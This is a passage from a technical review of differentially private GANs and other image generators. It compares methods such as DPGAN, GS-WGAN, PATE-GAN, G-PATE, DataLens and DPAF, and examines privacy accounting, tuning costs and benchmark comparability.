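Extra discriminator steps made the non-private GAN worse. When Bie and colleagues trained it with n_D = 10, keeping the number of generator steps at 45,000, FID worsened from 3.4 to 8.3 and accuracy fell from 97.0% to 91.3%. The extra steps therefore help only when something has weakened the discriminator. The private run with n_D = 10 had the same networks, batch size and number of steps for each network, but its FID was 103.4, so clipping and noise account for the whole difference between the two runs.

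Adding less noise also improves the results, but extra discriminator steps are a much better use of the privacy budget. With n_D kept at 1 and training shortened to hold ε at 10, the best result from lowering σ was an FID of 127.1 and an accuracy of 57.5%, at σ = 0.45. That is better than at σ = 1 but far from what a higher n_D achieves. Lower noise uses up the budget very quickly, and the lowest value tried, σ = 0.4, left only 360 steps. A GAN cannot learn much in a few hundred steps however accurate they are, so the result is still consistent with noise being the problem.

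Raising the discriminator's learning rate did not work either. With n_D = 1 and rates 5, 10 and 50 times the usual rate, FID stayed between 228 and 252 and accuracy never exceeded 54.5%. Larger steps amplify the noise along with the signal, while taking more steps lets the noise average out. A high n_D was still better when the learning rates of both networks were changed, but the best value rose from 50 to 200 with rates five times higher and to 100 with rates five times lower.

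Lowering the generator's learning rate would also give the discriminator more time to adapt, but none of the reported settings lowers that rate alone. The experiments also do not separate the effects of noise and clipping. Additional steps average out the noise but not the bias from clipping, so this bias may explain part of the remaining gap.

### Combining generators from different stages

Another approach accepts that private training is unstable and makes use of the generators it produces along the way. All of them are covered by the same guarantee, and a mixture can be better than the last one. Neunhoeffer, Wu and Dwork (2020), in *Private Post-GAN Boosting*, draw images from many saved generators, pool them, and then adjust how often each image appears in the final dataset. They repeat two steps:

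1. Choose the saved discriminator that best separates the real images from the current weighted pool. This uses the real images, so the choice is randomised to protect privacy, with better discriminators more likely to be picked.
2. Increase the weight of pooled images that the chosen discriminator D takes for real. The weight of image b is multiplied by exp(ηD(b)), where η sets the speed of the adjustment, and the weights are then rescaled to add up to one.

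The final dataset uses the average of the weights over all rounds. Because the first step uses some of the privacy budget, GAN training has to stop earlier to keep the total the same. Neunhoeffer and colleagues used 80% to 90% of the budget to train the GAN.

On MNIST at ε = 10, the method raised a version of the Inception Score from 8.07 to 8.58, on a scale where real digits score 9.93. Also using the averaged discriminator to reject unlikely images raised the score to 8.66. But reweighting can only select from what the generators have produced. In a test on artificial points in 25 clusters at ε = 1, reweighting raised the share of high-quality points from the private GAN from 3.1% to 4.4%, compared with 90.4% without privacy. Reweighting probably also helps less when n_D is well chosen, because the last generators are then among the best.

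### Evidence from later work

In their benchmark, Gong and colleagues measured 70.3% accuracy for DPGAN on Fashion-MNIST at ε = 10. This is close to the 71.7% that Bie and colleagues got from tuning n_D alone, and below their best result of 74.7%. The two groups used different classifiers and values of δ, so the agreement is only a rough check on performance and does not test the explanation.

The benchmark also includes a failed fix, which lowered DPGAN's accuracy from 70.3% to 55.4%. Gong and colleagues first trained the generator on noisy averages of the real images, a warm-up designed for diffusion models, which are a newer kind of image generator.

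Ponomareva and colleagues accept that more discriminator steps restore the balance, but note that matching the best non-private GANs remains difficult, especially at low ε. *PrAda-GAN* (Jia, Ma and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to tabular data. Its theoretical analysis includes an error term for the weaker discriminator that private training produces, and its algorithm takes several discriminator steps per generator step. The paper does not compare different numbers of steps, so the direct evidence for the explanation still comes mainly from the original experiments on MNIST.

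### What tuning costs in privacy

The stated ε covers a single training run, but Bie and colleagues chose the settings for that run after doing many other runs. For each batch size, they tried three noise levels and up to nine values of n_D, leaving out combinations that were sure to fail. This does no harm on MNIST because its images are public. A hospital that did the same with patient scans would have to count every run against its privacy budget.

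The total ε grows roughly with the square root of the number of runs, as *Private and Stable Test-Time Adaptation with Differential Privacy* (2026) notes for a different application. It grows faster when each run has a large ε. By the hand approximation, the total is about 16 for two runs with a planned budget of 10 each, 43 for nine such runs, and 94 for all 27 combinations for one batch size. A total of 94 gives no meaningful privacy guarantee. For nine runs at ε = 1, the total is about 3.1.

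These totals cover publishing the results of every run. A developer who releases only the best generator can get a lower total. *Private Selection from Private Candidates* (2018) introduced algorithms for this and described private tuning as "essentially for free". But according to *Privacy Profiles for Private Selection* (2024), the leading methods still add substantially to ε, and for a moderate number of candidates, adding up the runs with Rényi accounting often gives a lower total than the 2018 method. *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* (2024) constructs a case in which the true privacy loss almost reaches the general bound for such methods, so no much better bound can hold for every case. According to the same paper, researchers still commonly tune at length and report the privacy loss of only one run.

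Bie and colleagues acknowledge that because the best n_D depends on the dataset, searching for it could make results worse overall once the search counts against the privacy budget. Their adaptive schedule reduces this problem, since trying two thresholds gave better results than the much larger search over n_D. Developers can also tune on public images and transfer the settings, which uses none of the privacy budget. The best n_D differed by a factor of two between MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but an error of that size may not matter much. On MNIST, using 100 instead of 50 raised FID by 2.5, whereas using 1 raised it by 187.

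## Does it help to add the noise somewhere other than the discriminator?

DPGAN's noise makes every version of the discriminator private, although the data holder normally deletes the discriminator after training and releases only the generator or its images. The generator learns about the real images only through the gradients that the discriminator passes back, so adding noise to those gradients would be enough to protect what the holder releases. The discriminator could then train on the real images without clipping or noise and keep pace with the generator.

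With noise on the gradients returned to the generator, every generator step uses some of the privacy budget and discriminator steps use none, the reverse of DPGAN. The data holder also has to keep the discriminator secret permanently, because a network trained without noise may have memorised private images.

### GS-WGAN: noise on the returning gradient

Chen, Orekondy and Fritz (2020), in *GS-WGAN*, use the chain rule to split the generator's gradient into two parts:

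$$\nabla_{\theta_G} L_G = \underbrace{\nabla_{G(z)} L_G}_{\text{upstream}} \cdot \underbrace{J_{\theta_G} G(z)}_{\text{local}}$$

The upstream part describes how the generator's loss would change if each pixel of the generated image changed. It comes from the discriminator, so it depends on the private images. The local part describes how each pixel would change if the generator's parameters changed, and it depends only on the generator and the random input z. GS-WGAN therefore clips the upstream part, adds noise to it, and then multiplies the result by the local part, which counts as post-processing. For an MNIST digit, the noise has 784 coordinates, one per pixel, however large the networks are, compared with 1.72 million in DPGAN.

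With a standard GAN loss, Chen and colleagues measured gradient lengths of 12 ± 10, so a typical clipping norm would remove most of the signal. They use a Wasserstein GAN instead. The theory behind it limits how steeply the discriminator's scores may change: moving an image by a distance d may change its score by at most d. For the ideal discriminator, the gradient of the score has length 1 almost everywhere on real and generated images. Training encourages this with a penalty in the discriminator's loss,

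$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\|\nabla D(u x + (1-u)\tilde{x})\|_2 - 1\right)^2\right]$$

where x is a real image, x̃ a generated one, and u a random number between 0 and 1. The generator's loss is −D(G(z)), so the upstream gradient has the same length as the gradient of the score and stays close to 1. A clipping norm of C = 1 then removes little, and developers do not have to search for a good value. Clipping is still necessary, because the penalty only encourages short gradients and the privacy proof needs a firm limit.

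The noise in GS-WGAN has to hide a larger change than in DPGAN, where an extra image changes the sum of gradients by at most C. GS-WGAN's discriminator has already been trained on the private images, and no bound is available on how much one of them affects it. The proof therefore assumes that a single image could reverse the whole upstream gradient, a change of 2C. At the published setting of σ = 1.07, the noise on one MNIST gradient has a length of about 30, while the gradient has a length of at most 1. Averaging over a batch of generated images reduces this imbalance but does not remove it.

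GS-WGAN makes up for this by using many discriminators. Chen and colleagues divide the 60,000 training images into 1,000 separate subsets and train one discriminator on each. Every generator step uses one discriminator, chosen at random, so a given private image influences one step in 1,000 on average. Each discriminator first trains for 2,000 steps with a temporary generator. This doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee because the temporary generators are never released. The main run then takes 20,000 generator steps, so it uses each discriminator only about 20 times.

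With more subsets, each step reveals less, but each discriminator has fewer images to learn from (60 with 1,000 subsets). Chen and colleagues tried between 250 and 1,500 subsets and found that 1,000 worked well and that using more did not reliably help.

### The privacy cost of a GS-WGAN step

For one generated image, a possible change of 2C and noise of standard deviation σC give a Rényi divergence of 2α/σ² at order α. A batch of B generated images costs

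$$r(\alpha) = \frac{2B\alpha}{\sigma^2}$$

before the reduction for choosing a discriminator at random. Large batches of generated images, which are free in DPGAN's generator steps, therefore cost privacy here.

This formula is hard to reconcile with the ε of 10 that Chen and colleagues report. With σ = 1.07, 1,000 subsets, 20,000 steps and δ = 10⁻⁵, their formulas give an ε of about 8.4 if each step uses one generated image, and about 55 if it uses two. If σ instead measured the noise relative to the full change of 2C, four images per step would fit the budget, still far fewer than a normal batch. The total ε would also be lower if each image went to a separately chosen discriminator, but the published algorithm sends the whole batch to the same one. Anyone relying on the stated budget should recalculate it first.

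The design also suits images spread over many devices. Each device keeps its own discriminator and sends only noisy gradients. In a test on handwriting from several hundred people, each update took about 150 kilobytes, compared with 39 megabytes for an earlier method that sends network parameters. However, ε was about 599, which gives no meaningful protection.

### Discriminators that vote

Another family of methods builds on private aggregation of teacher ensembles (PATE), a technique for training classifiers. The developer splits the private data into separate subsets, trains one "teacher" network on each, and adds noise to the count of the teachers' votes. Each image can change only one teacher's vote, so the noise hides its influence. When thousands of teachers agree, the noise has little effect on the result.

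*PATE-GAN* (Jordon, Yoon and van der Schaar, 2019) adapted this to GANs. The teachers are discriminators that vote on whether each generated image is real or fake. A separate student discriminator trains on the generated images, using the noisy results of the vote as labels, and the generator trains against the student.

The student never receives a real image, so it can learn what real data look like only if the generator already produces some realistic examples, as Long, Lin and colleagues (2019) point out in *Scalable Differentially Private Generative Student Model via PATE*. This is reasonable to expect with short records but not with images. When Chen and colleagues tried PATE-GAN on images, all the teachers soon classified every generated image as fake, and the student and generator had nothing left to learn from. Changing the starting values, network sizes and numbers of updates delayed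 the problem, but training always stalled within 1,000 iterations. PATE-GAN is nonetheless one of the two most cited private generators based on deep learning, according to *The Elusive Pursuit of Replicating PATE-GAN* (2024), which examined six public versions of its code.

Long and colleagues removed the student. In their method, G-PATE, the teachers vote directly on how to change each generated image:

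1. Each teacher computes the gradient of its loss with respect to the image's pixels, which shows how to alter the image so that it fools that teacher better.
2. A random matrix, the same for all teachers, reduces each gradient from 784 numbers to 10.
3. For each of the 10 numbers, the teachers vote for the range of values that contains theirs.
4. The algorithm adds noise to the counts and, if enough teachers seem to agree, takes the midpoint of the winning range.
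5. It converts the 10 results back into 784 pixel changes and trains the generator to produce the altered image.

With more teachers, the noise is smaller relative to the vote counts, but each teacher gets fewer images. With 4,000 teachers, each has only 15 MNIST digits. Downstream accuracy at ε = 1 still rose from 42.4% with 2,000 teachers to 56.3% with 4,000, although Long and colleagues also changed the noise and the number of dimensions between these runs.

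G-PATE counts less privacy loss when the teachers agree strongly. The resulting ε depends on the private images, so publishing it can itself leak information. Chen and colleagues therefore left G-PATE out of their comparison across privacy budgets.

In *DataLens*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2021) argue that random projection distorts the gradient's direction too much. Each teacher instead votes only on the k pixels where its gradient is largest. It scales these values to between −1 and 1, then randomly rounds each to −1 or +1 with probabilities that keep the average correct. For example, 0.6 becomes +1 with 80% probability and −1 otherwise. The algorithm adds up the votes for each pixel, adds noise, and keeps the sign of the total only if the total passes a threshold. All other pixels get zero.

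If one private image reversed all k votes of its teacher, the vector of totals would change by 2√k, so each generated image adds 2kα/σ² to the privacy loss at order α. Wang and colleagues do not use the lower privacy-loss bound that applies when teachers agree. With so many pixels, no single combined result is likely enough for that bound to help, and without it ε does not depend on the private images. They also prove that ordinary gradient descent converges under this kind of compression, but the proof does not cover the joint training of a GAN's two competing networks.

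| Method | What the budget pays for | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| GS-WGAN | A noisy value for every pixel of each generated image | Much of the gradient's direction, because the noise is far longer than the gradient |
| PATE-GAN | One noisy real-or-fake label per generated image | The teachers' information about how to improve the image |
| G-PATE | 10 noisy votes per generated image | All but 10 random directions, and differences within each range |
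| DataLens | k noisy votes per generated image | Gradient sizes, weaker pixels, and pixels on which teachers disagree |

### Adding a classifier to GS-WGAN

*Private Image Generation with Dual-Purpose Auxiliary Classifier* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) extends GS-WGAN by adding a classifier that predicts each image's class and helps guide the generator. The discriminator judges whether an image looks real, but a realistic-looking digit can still be hard to identify. The classifier is retrained from scratch at every generator step, for 10 steps on generated images and then 10 on private ones, all without noise. In the best setting, the discriminator contributes 80% of the generator's loss and the classifier 20%.

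The privacy argument from GS-WGAN applies here too, because the classifier's feedback reaches the generator only through the gradient at the generated image, where the algorithm clips it and adds noise. The noise level and number of steps are the same as in GS-WGAN, so the question about its stated ε also applies.

The order of training matters most. On Fashion-MNIST, the full method lowered FID from 131 to 91. When the classifier trained on real and generated images together, FID fell only to 128. Training on only one of the two kinds gave slightly better FIDs than the full method, 87 and 88, but lower downstream accuracy. Chen, Liu and colleagues suggest that mixing real and generated images produces confusing gradients because they look so different.

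### DPAF: noise in the forward pass

*DPAF* (Lin, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) adds part of the noise while images pass forward through the discriminator, before it computes any gradients. The early layers turn each image into a set of feature maps, which are grids of numbers that record where certain patterns occur. DPAF scales every map to a fixed length, adds up the maps of all images in the batch, and adds noise to the totals. With m maps of p × p numbers, each image contributes a vector of length p√m, and DPAF uses this length to set the amount of noise. The later layers receive only the noisy totals, so they can train without clipping or further noise.

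The early layers of DPAF's discriminator still process individual private images, so they need DP-SGD. DPAF trains the first block of layers in advance, as part of a temporary classifier, and freezes it. It then trains the middle block together with the generator. Of a total privacy budget of 10, the first block gets 0.1, the middle block 9.8 and the noisy totals 0.1. Nearly all of the budget therefore still goes to DP-SGD inside the discriminator, though on fewer layers.

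Large batches work well for DP-SGD, but summing features over many images obscures the detail in each one. DPAF therefore updates the later layers after every batch of 64 and the middle block only after every eighth batch, using the images from all eight. It skips the summing when it updates the generator, so that the discriminator scores each image separately.

The privacy proof has a gap in its treatment of the first block. The later layers of the temporary classifier train on the same private images without noise, and the first block's gradients pass through them. Removing one image changes those layers, which changes the gradients of all the other images. The same kind of dependence between images rules out batch normalisation in DPGAN's discriminator. Discarding the later layers afterwards does not help, because they have already influenced the first block. GS-WGAN avoids this problem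 because its limit of 2C holds whatever the discriminators have learned.

Closing the gap seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. When Lin and colleagues tested an untrained first block with random values, the accuracy of classifying gender on CelebA faces at ε = 1 fell from 80.2% to 77.4%.

### Error feedback and a reconstruction loss

Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Differential Privacy Image Generation with Reconstruction Loss and Noise Injection*, build on the dual-purpose classifier and try to correct the bias from clipping. Their algorithm keeps a running record e of what clipping has removed, and returns part of it at each step:

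$$v_t = \text{clip}_{C_1}(g_t) + \text{clip}_{C_2}(e_t), \qquad e_{t+1} = e_t + g_t - v_t$$

The update is v_t plus noise. If clipping repeatedly shortens gradients in the same direction, the record grows in that direction, and later updates restore some of what clipping removed. The method keeps separate records for the discriminators, the classifier and an encoder (a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers).

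Ma and Zhang also add random noise inside the generator, which increases variety but is unrelated to privacy. To preserve details such as the handles of bags, they add a reconstruction loss, the squared distance between a generated image G(z) and a private image x. The sign in the printed formula is presumably a misprint, because it would push generated images away from real ones.

The reconstruction loss uses private images directly to train the generator. Its gradient at the generated image is proportional to G(z) − x, so without noise, anyone who knew G(z) could work out x from it. Ma and Zhang clip the gradient of the generator's whole loss at the generated image and add noise to it. This covers the reconstruction loss, provided the code applies the clipping and noise to that loss's gradient along with those of the other terms.

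The encoder may give private information a second path to the generator. Normally, an encoder turns a private image into the input z, and the generator tries to rebuild the image from z. Both z and the local part of the gradient, which receives no noise, would then contain private information. The published algorithm draws z at random, which closes this path. But it then compares each generated image with an unrelated real one, which would favour blurred averages over details. Ma and Zhang do not explain what the encoder does, so it is unclear whether it affects the generator.

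GS-WGAN's privacy accounting relies on each private image affecting only the steps that use its own subset's discriminator. The error records break this condition because they carry gradients from one step to the next, so an image from one subset can influence later steps that use other subsets. Ma and Zhang increase the noise to allow for the records, but for the proof they cite earlier work on error feedback in DP-SGD. They do not show that this proof covers training that alternates between many discriminators, so their stated budget of ε = 10 is unsupported until someone does.

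The benefit of error feedback is also unclear because no experiment tests it separately. On CelebA, adding noise inside the generator lowered FID from 140 to 98, and the reconstruction loss lowered it to 99. The complete method reached 114, worse than either change alone.

### A well-tuned DPGAN catches up

The early evidence for moving the noise came from comparisons with poorly tuned DPGANs. Chen, Orekondy and Fritz used code from Torkzadehmahani and colleagues that took one discriminator step per generator step, and Long and colleagues used five steps, but DPGAN needs 50 to 100 with small batches. Bie and colleagues tuned DPGAN and reached 95.1% downstream accuracy on MNIST at ε = 10, compared with 80% in the original GS-WGAN paper.

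This result removes much of the case for the newer schemes, since noise in the discriminator is clearly less harmful than their comparisons suggested. It does not show that moving the noise is a bad idea, because the networks also differed. In GS-WGAN's comparison, a GAN without privacy reached only 84% on MNIST, four points above the private version. The non-private GAN of Bie and colleagues reached 97.0%, about two points above their best private one. Most of the 15-point difference between the two private methods therefore probably comes from the networks and training recipes rather than from where the noise is added.

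DPGAN ranks less well on faces. Lin and colleagues compared the methods on 64 × 64 pixel CelebA images. At ε = 10, the tuned DPGAN reached 71.4% accuracy for gender, ahead of GS-WGAN at 61.4% but behind DataLens at 72.9% and DPAF at 82.6%. For hair colour, it reached 54.0%, against 62.2% for DataLens. More discriminator steps did not help with hair colour, as accuracy fell from 54.0% with one step per generator step to 37.3% with 200. Lin and colleagues developed DPAF and had to adapt other groups' code to larger images, so their figures may understate what the older methods can do. None of these papers includes a fair test, which would train the same networks with equal tuning effort, once with noise in the discriminator and once with noise on the gradient returned to the generator.

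## Can scores from different papers be compared?

Published scores for private generators support only rough comparisons. When Chen and colleagues introduced GS-WGAN, they reported a downstream accuracy of 80% on MNIST at ε = 10, against 63% for their own run of DPGAN. Long and colleagues, who developed G-PATE, got 80.1% from DPGAN at the same ε, which would eliminate GS-WGAN's advantage.

### One method, several scores

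The table compares MNIST scores from Chen and colleagues' runs with scores that Bie and colleagues collected from other papers, all for ε = 10. DP-MERF trains a generator to match noisy averages of image features. Its second pair of scores comes from a 2021 paper by Cao and colleagues, and the other two pairs come from Long and colleagues.

| Method | FID, run by Chen and colleagues | Accuracy, same run | FID, other paper | Accuracy, other paper |
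|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPGAN | 179.2 | 63% | 304.9 | 80.1% |
| G-PATE | 177.2 | 51% | 150.6 | 80.9% |
| DP-MERF | 247.5 | 63% | 116.3 | 82.1% |

G-PATE scored 30 points higher when its developers tested it than when a competitor did. This is unsurprising, because researchers usually know their own method best and spend more time tuning it. That cannot explain the difference between the two DPGAN scores, because both came from groups promoting methods other than DPGAN. It is also unclear which DPGAN was better, since the one with higher accuracy had a much worse FID.

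Summary tables can hide such conflicts. In their opening overview, Bie and colleagues give earlier DPGANs an FID of 179.16 and an accuracy of 80.11%. The first number comes from Chen and colleagues and the second from Long and colleagues, so no single generator achieved both. They explain in the caption that the row combines the best reported results. This is generous to the older work, but a reader who copies the row into another table would wrongly attribute both scores to one generator.

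Comparisons can also leave out the strongest competitor. In January 2026, Ma and Zhang claimed the best results on almost every measure, including an FID of 49.4 on MNIST at ε = 10. The best of the three competitors in their table scores 54.1. But Bie and colleagues had published an FID of 12.8 for the same dataset and nominal privacy budget in 2023, in a paper that Ma and Zhang do not cite.

Differences in measurement are unlikely to explain a fourfold gap. Both papers report an FID of about 1.0 for real digits and about 1.5 for real clothing, which suggests that they use the same scale. Accuracy is also higher for the older result, at 95.1% against 86% for the better of Ma and Zhang's two classifiers.

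### A benchmark with matched models

Gong and colleagues built DPImageBench to remove as many of these differences as possible. It runs twelve methods in one framework:

- DPGAN and GS-WGAN, which are GANs.
- DP-MERF, DP-NTK and DP-Kernel, which train a generator to match noisy statistics of the private images, without a discriminator.
- Six diffusion models: DPDM, DP-FETA, PDP-Diffusion, DP-LDM, DP-LoRA and PrivImage.
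- Private Evolution, which steers an existing generator towards the private images without training it.

The seven private datasets are MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, CelebA, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 categories), EuroSAT (satellite images) and Camelyon (microscope images of lymph-node tissue). In the main comparison, Gong and colleagues shrink larger pictures to 32 × 32 pixels. They score each generator on 60,000 of its images.

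Most of the generators, in both GANs and diffusion models, have about 3.8 million parameters. GS-WGAN keeps a different network because it performed poorly with the shared one. Even when the generators are the same size, the number of parameters that receive noise differs. In DPGAN, DP-SGD adds noise only to the gradient of the discriminator, which has another 1.6 million parameters. In a diffusion model such as DPDM, it adds noise to the gradient of all 3.8 million generator parameters.

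Shared training settings also suit some methods better than others. On MNIST, the benchmark trains DPGAN for 2,196 steps with batches of 4,096. Bie and colleagues' basic setup trains for 450,000 steps with batches of 128, which uses each image about six times as often. The benchmark therefore probably understates what a well-tuned DPGAN can do. Gong and colleagues mostly kept the default settings from each method's published code, partly because they do not count the privacy loss from tuning, and they acknowledge that better settings could raise the scores.

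### Which classifier, and which version of it

Downstream accuracy depends on the classifier as well as the images. Chen and colleagues trained several kinds of classifier on GS-WGAN's digits and tested them on real ones. A convolutional network reached 80% accuracy, while the average over all the classifiers was 60%. The choice of classifier can also change which method ranks higher. DP-MERF scored nine points higher than a variant of itself with a simple fully connected network, but five points lower with a convolutional one.

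A weak classifier also limits the accuracy that any generator can score. When trained on real images, the best classifier in the DP-MERF paper got only 87.9% on Fashion-MNIST, whereas those in DPImageBench reach 94.5%. DPImageBench uses three modern image networks for this reason.

Even with one type of network, somebody has to decide when to stop training it. Accuracy rises and falls from one pass over the data to the next, and the benchmark trains its classifiers for 50 passes on most datasets and up to 200 on CIFAR. Gong and colleagues compare four ways of choosing the version to report:

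| Procedure | How it works | Drawback | Papers that use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed stopping point | Train for a preset number of passes and test once | The preset number may be too low or too high | DP-MERF, DP-NTK, DP-Kernel |
| Private test set | Keep the version with the highest accuracy on the test images | Inflates the score and uses private images without noise | GS-WGAN, Private Evolution, DP-LoRA, DP-FETA, PrivImage |
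| Generated validation set | Keep the version that does best on generated images | Generated images differ from real ones, so the choice may be poor | DPDM, DP-LDM |
| Noisy private validation set | Keep the version that seems best on separate private images, after adding noise to the results | Leaves fewer private images for training the generator | DPImageBench |

Choosing the best version of a classifier by its test-set accuracy inflates the reported score, because the highest of many measurements is partly due to luck. Suppose 50 versions all have a true accuracy of 90%. On 10,000 test images, chance moves each measured accuracy by about 0.3 points. If the 50 measurement errors were independent, the highest score would be about 0.7 points too high on average. Successive versions of a network make many of the same mistakes, so the inflation is probably smaller.

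The choice also raises a separate privacy problem. If the test images are confidential, the people in them are not protected, because the choice depends on those images and nothing masks their influence. The guarantee for the training images still holds. Gong and colleagues argue that the choice may break it because the test and training images come from the same distribution, but a shared distribution is not enough to do that, since differential privacy protects individual records.

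The fourth procedure fixes both problems by reserving some private images for validation, 5,000 in the case of MNIST:

1. Count how many validation images each version of the classifier gets right.
2. Add random noise to each count, drawn from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε.
3. Keep the version with the highest noisy count, and measure its accuracy on the test set.

At ε = 1, the noise typically changes a count by only one or two images out of 5,000, so it affects the choice of classifier only when two versions are almost equally good. The procedure also does not raise the total ε. The validation images are not used to train the generator, so each private image affects either the generator or the choice of classifier, and the total ε is the larger of the ε values for these two steps, not their sum.

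At ε = 1, average accuracy is 1.33 points lower with the noisy private validation set than with validation on the test set, and 4.48 points lower with validation on generated images. At ε = 10, the differences shrink to 1.12 and 3.00 points, which is consistent with better generated images making a better validation set. Individual results can change far more. For DP-Kernel on EuroSAT, validation on generated images lowers accuracy by 21.2 points at ε = 1 and 24.9 at ε = 10. DPGAN's accuracy on Fashion-MNIST at ε = 10 is 76.5% with validation on the test set and 70.3% with noisy validation.

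The average differences of 1.33 and 4.48 points may be partly due to chance variation between training runs. On MNIST at ε = 1, DP-LoRA scores 76.6% when the classifier is chosen with the test set and 82.2% when it is chosen with noisy validation. If both procedures had chosen from the same classifiers, the test-set choice would have scored at least as high, so they must have chosen from different training runs. Variation between runs can be large. Bie and colleagues found a standard deviation of 4.4 points in accuracy across three runs on CelebA.

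### What FID misses

FID uses features from Inception-v3, a network trained on colour photographs, so these features may not capture what matters in a grey handwritten digit. Gong and colleagues warn that the Inception Score is meaningful only for natural images. They do not extend the warning to FID, but FID relies on the same network.

The Inception Score also depends on the network used to compute it. GS-WGAN's digits score 9.23 in the paper by Chen and colleagues and 2.37 in DPImageBench, although the FIDs are fairly close, at 61.3 and 47.7. The Inception Score cannot exceed the number of categories that the network distinguishes. Chen and colleagues report 9.80 for real digits, just under the limit of 10 for a classifier of the ten digits, which suggests that they used one. DPImageBench uses Inception-v3, whose categories are everyday objects.

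FID can change greatly with image size. DP-LDM, a diffusion model that works on compressed images, has an FID of 99.1 on MNIST in DPImageBench, which uses the original 28 × 28 pixels. DP-LDM's developers had enlarged the digits to 32 × 32, and when Gong and colleagues did the same, its FID fell to 13.4. The FID of DP-LoRA, a related method, fell from 95.4 to 12.1. In a table that mixed the two sizes, the same method could rank near the top or near the bottom, depending on which size was used to test it.

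Gong and colleagues suggest that these two models reproduce the shapes that identify a digit but lose realistic detail. But in their own resizing test, most of the high score appeared to come from image size rather than lost detail. Classifiers trained on the two models' digits at 28 × 28 pixels reached 95.5% and 97.1% accuracy, so the images were useful for training.

Some methods have no FID. PSG produces only 20 images per class, which are used to train classifiers. Bie and colleagues leave its FID blank because 200 images in total are too few to determine how all the Inception features vary together. PSG's accuracy on MNIST at ε = 10 is still 95.6%, slightly above that of Bie and colleagues' best DPGAN.

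FID also cannot detect copying. A program that published the private training images would provide no privacy, yet it would get a nearly perfect score because the features of those images have almost the same mean and covariance as those of other real images.

### Precision, recall and Feature Likelihood Divergence

FID combines realism and variety in one number. Precision and recall separate them by checking whether each image has a close neighbour in the other set, where "close" means within a distance r in the space of Inception features:

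$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{generated images with a real image within } r}{\text{all generated images}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{real images with a generated image within } r}{\text{all real images}}$$

A digit generator that drew only flawless 1s would have a precision near 1 but a recall of about 0.1, because it would miss the other nine digits. DPGAN's results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 10 follow this pattern. Its precision of 0.67 is the highest in the benchmark, but its recall is 0.01 and its FID is 138.7. It produces a few kinds of picture that lie close to real ones and misses almost everything else in the dataset.

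Precision and recall don't detect copying either, because a copied image is at distance zero from a real one and counts as a success. Feature Likelihood Divergence (FLD) is meant to detect it. It centres a probability distribution on each generated image in feature space and uses the training images to set each distribution's width. It then measures how much probability these distributions assign to real images that the generator has never had access to. A copy of a training image gets a very narrow distribution, which assigns almost no probability to new images and so raises the score (lower is better).

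A negative FLD nominally means that the generated images are better than the original dataset, but they can still be less useful for training a classifier. Gong and colleagues reported an FLD of −5.9 for PDP-Diffusion on Camelyon at ε = 10. A classifier trained on its images was 84.8% accurate, compared with 87.7% for one trained on the real images.

DPImageBench also includes ImageReward, a model that predicts which images people would prefer. ImageReward gave negative scores to every method on every dataset. Gong and colleagues attribute this to the images' low resolution, since the model was developed for 1024 × 1024 pixel images.

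### When FID and accuracy disagree

In the benchmark, Private Evolution has a much better FID than DPGAN on Fashion-MNIST at ε = 10 (23.1 against 76.9) but a lower downstream accuracy (57.8% against 70.3%). This is probably because Private Evolution's underlying generator learned from public photographs. Its pictures are sharp and varied, but they may not show clearly which kind of garment they represent.

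Noise can even worsen FID while improving downstream accuracy. In *No Free Lunch for Synthetic Images under Data Scarcity Conditions*, Arroyo Galende, Almodóvar and colleagues (2026) trained a GAN on only 100 MNIST digits, ten per class, with increasing noise on the discriminator's gradients. As the noise level rose from 0 to 0.3, FID worsened from 50.0 to 92.3, while downstream accuracy rose from about 40% to 50%. Without noise, the GAN produced only a few kinds of image. The noise seems to have kept the discriminator from memorising the 100 digits, which led the generator to produce more varied images.

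This does not mean that privacy generally improves GANs. With so few images, almost any measure against memorisation may help, but with 60,000 images noise makes GANs worse. Arroyo Galende and colleagues report their results by noise level without a formal ε, so their scores cannot be compared with others at a fixed privacy budget.

The same experiments included a variational autoencoder, a generator that learns to compress images and rebuild them. Adding noise worsened its FID from 28.0 to 169.0 and made its digits blurry, but its peak signal-to-noise ratio, which measures error pixel by pixel, improved from 9.89 to 11.00. Blurred images avoid large errors at any one pixel, so blurring can improve this ratio while worsening FID.

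### The same ε with different meanings

Two generators with a stated ε of 10 may not protect privacy equally, because papers differ in δ, in how they define neighbouring datasets and in how they add up the privacy loss.

The same training run has a larger ε when δ is smaller. The difference can be modest. Under the hand approximation for 450,000 DPGAN steps on MNIST, ε is about 10.8 at δ = 10⁻⁵ and 11.4 at δ = 1.7 × 10⁻⁶, which is roughly the δ that DPImageBench uses. δ must also stay below one divided by the number of training images. Ma and Zhang use δ = 10⁻⁵ for CelebA with 162,770 training images, which is above the limit of about 6 × 10⁻⁶. Bie and colleagues use 10⁻⁶ for CelebA. They put the CelebA results of DataLens, and the 64 × 64 results of several other GANs, in a separate part of their table because both δ and the image size differ from their own.

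The definition of neighbouring datasets matters more for some methods than for others. With DP-SGD, the same noise gives a weaker guarantee when neighbouring datasets differ by replacing an image than by adding or removing one, because replacement can change the sum of clipped gradients by 2C instead of C. DP-MERF, DP-NTK and DP-Kernel use the replacement definition, but Gong and colleagues prove that these methods' ε stays the same when images are added or removed instead.

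The proof uses the fact that these methods protect an average of feature vectors, each of length at most 1. Replacing one of m vectors moves the average by at most 2/m. Adding an m-th vector φ to m − 1 others with average μ moves it by

$$\frac{\varphi - \mu}{m}$$

which also has a length of at most 2/m, because φ and μ each have a length of at most 1. The largest possible change is the same in both cases, so the methods need the same noise.

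The accounting method has a smaller effect. The tighter calculation lowers ε from 10 to 9.32 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and from 10 to 9.39 on CelebA. For the runs with the smaller budget, it lowers ε from 1 to 0.912. Bie and colleagues note that some earlier papers used looser methods than either of theirs, so those papers overstate their ε.

These corrections are valid only if the privacy proof is right and the code follows it. Gong and colleagues excluded one method, DP-Promise, because they found an error in its proof. They did not test whether the code for the other twelve provides the stated protection, partly because most existing tests are designed for classifiers or for data other than images.

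## How far do private GANs fall behind on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST?

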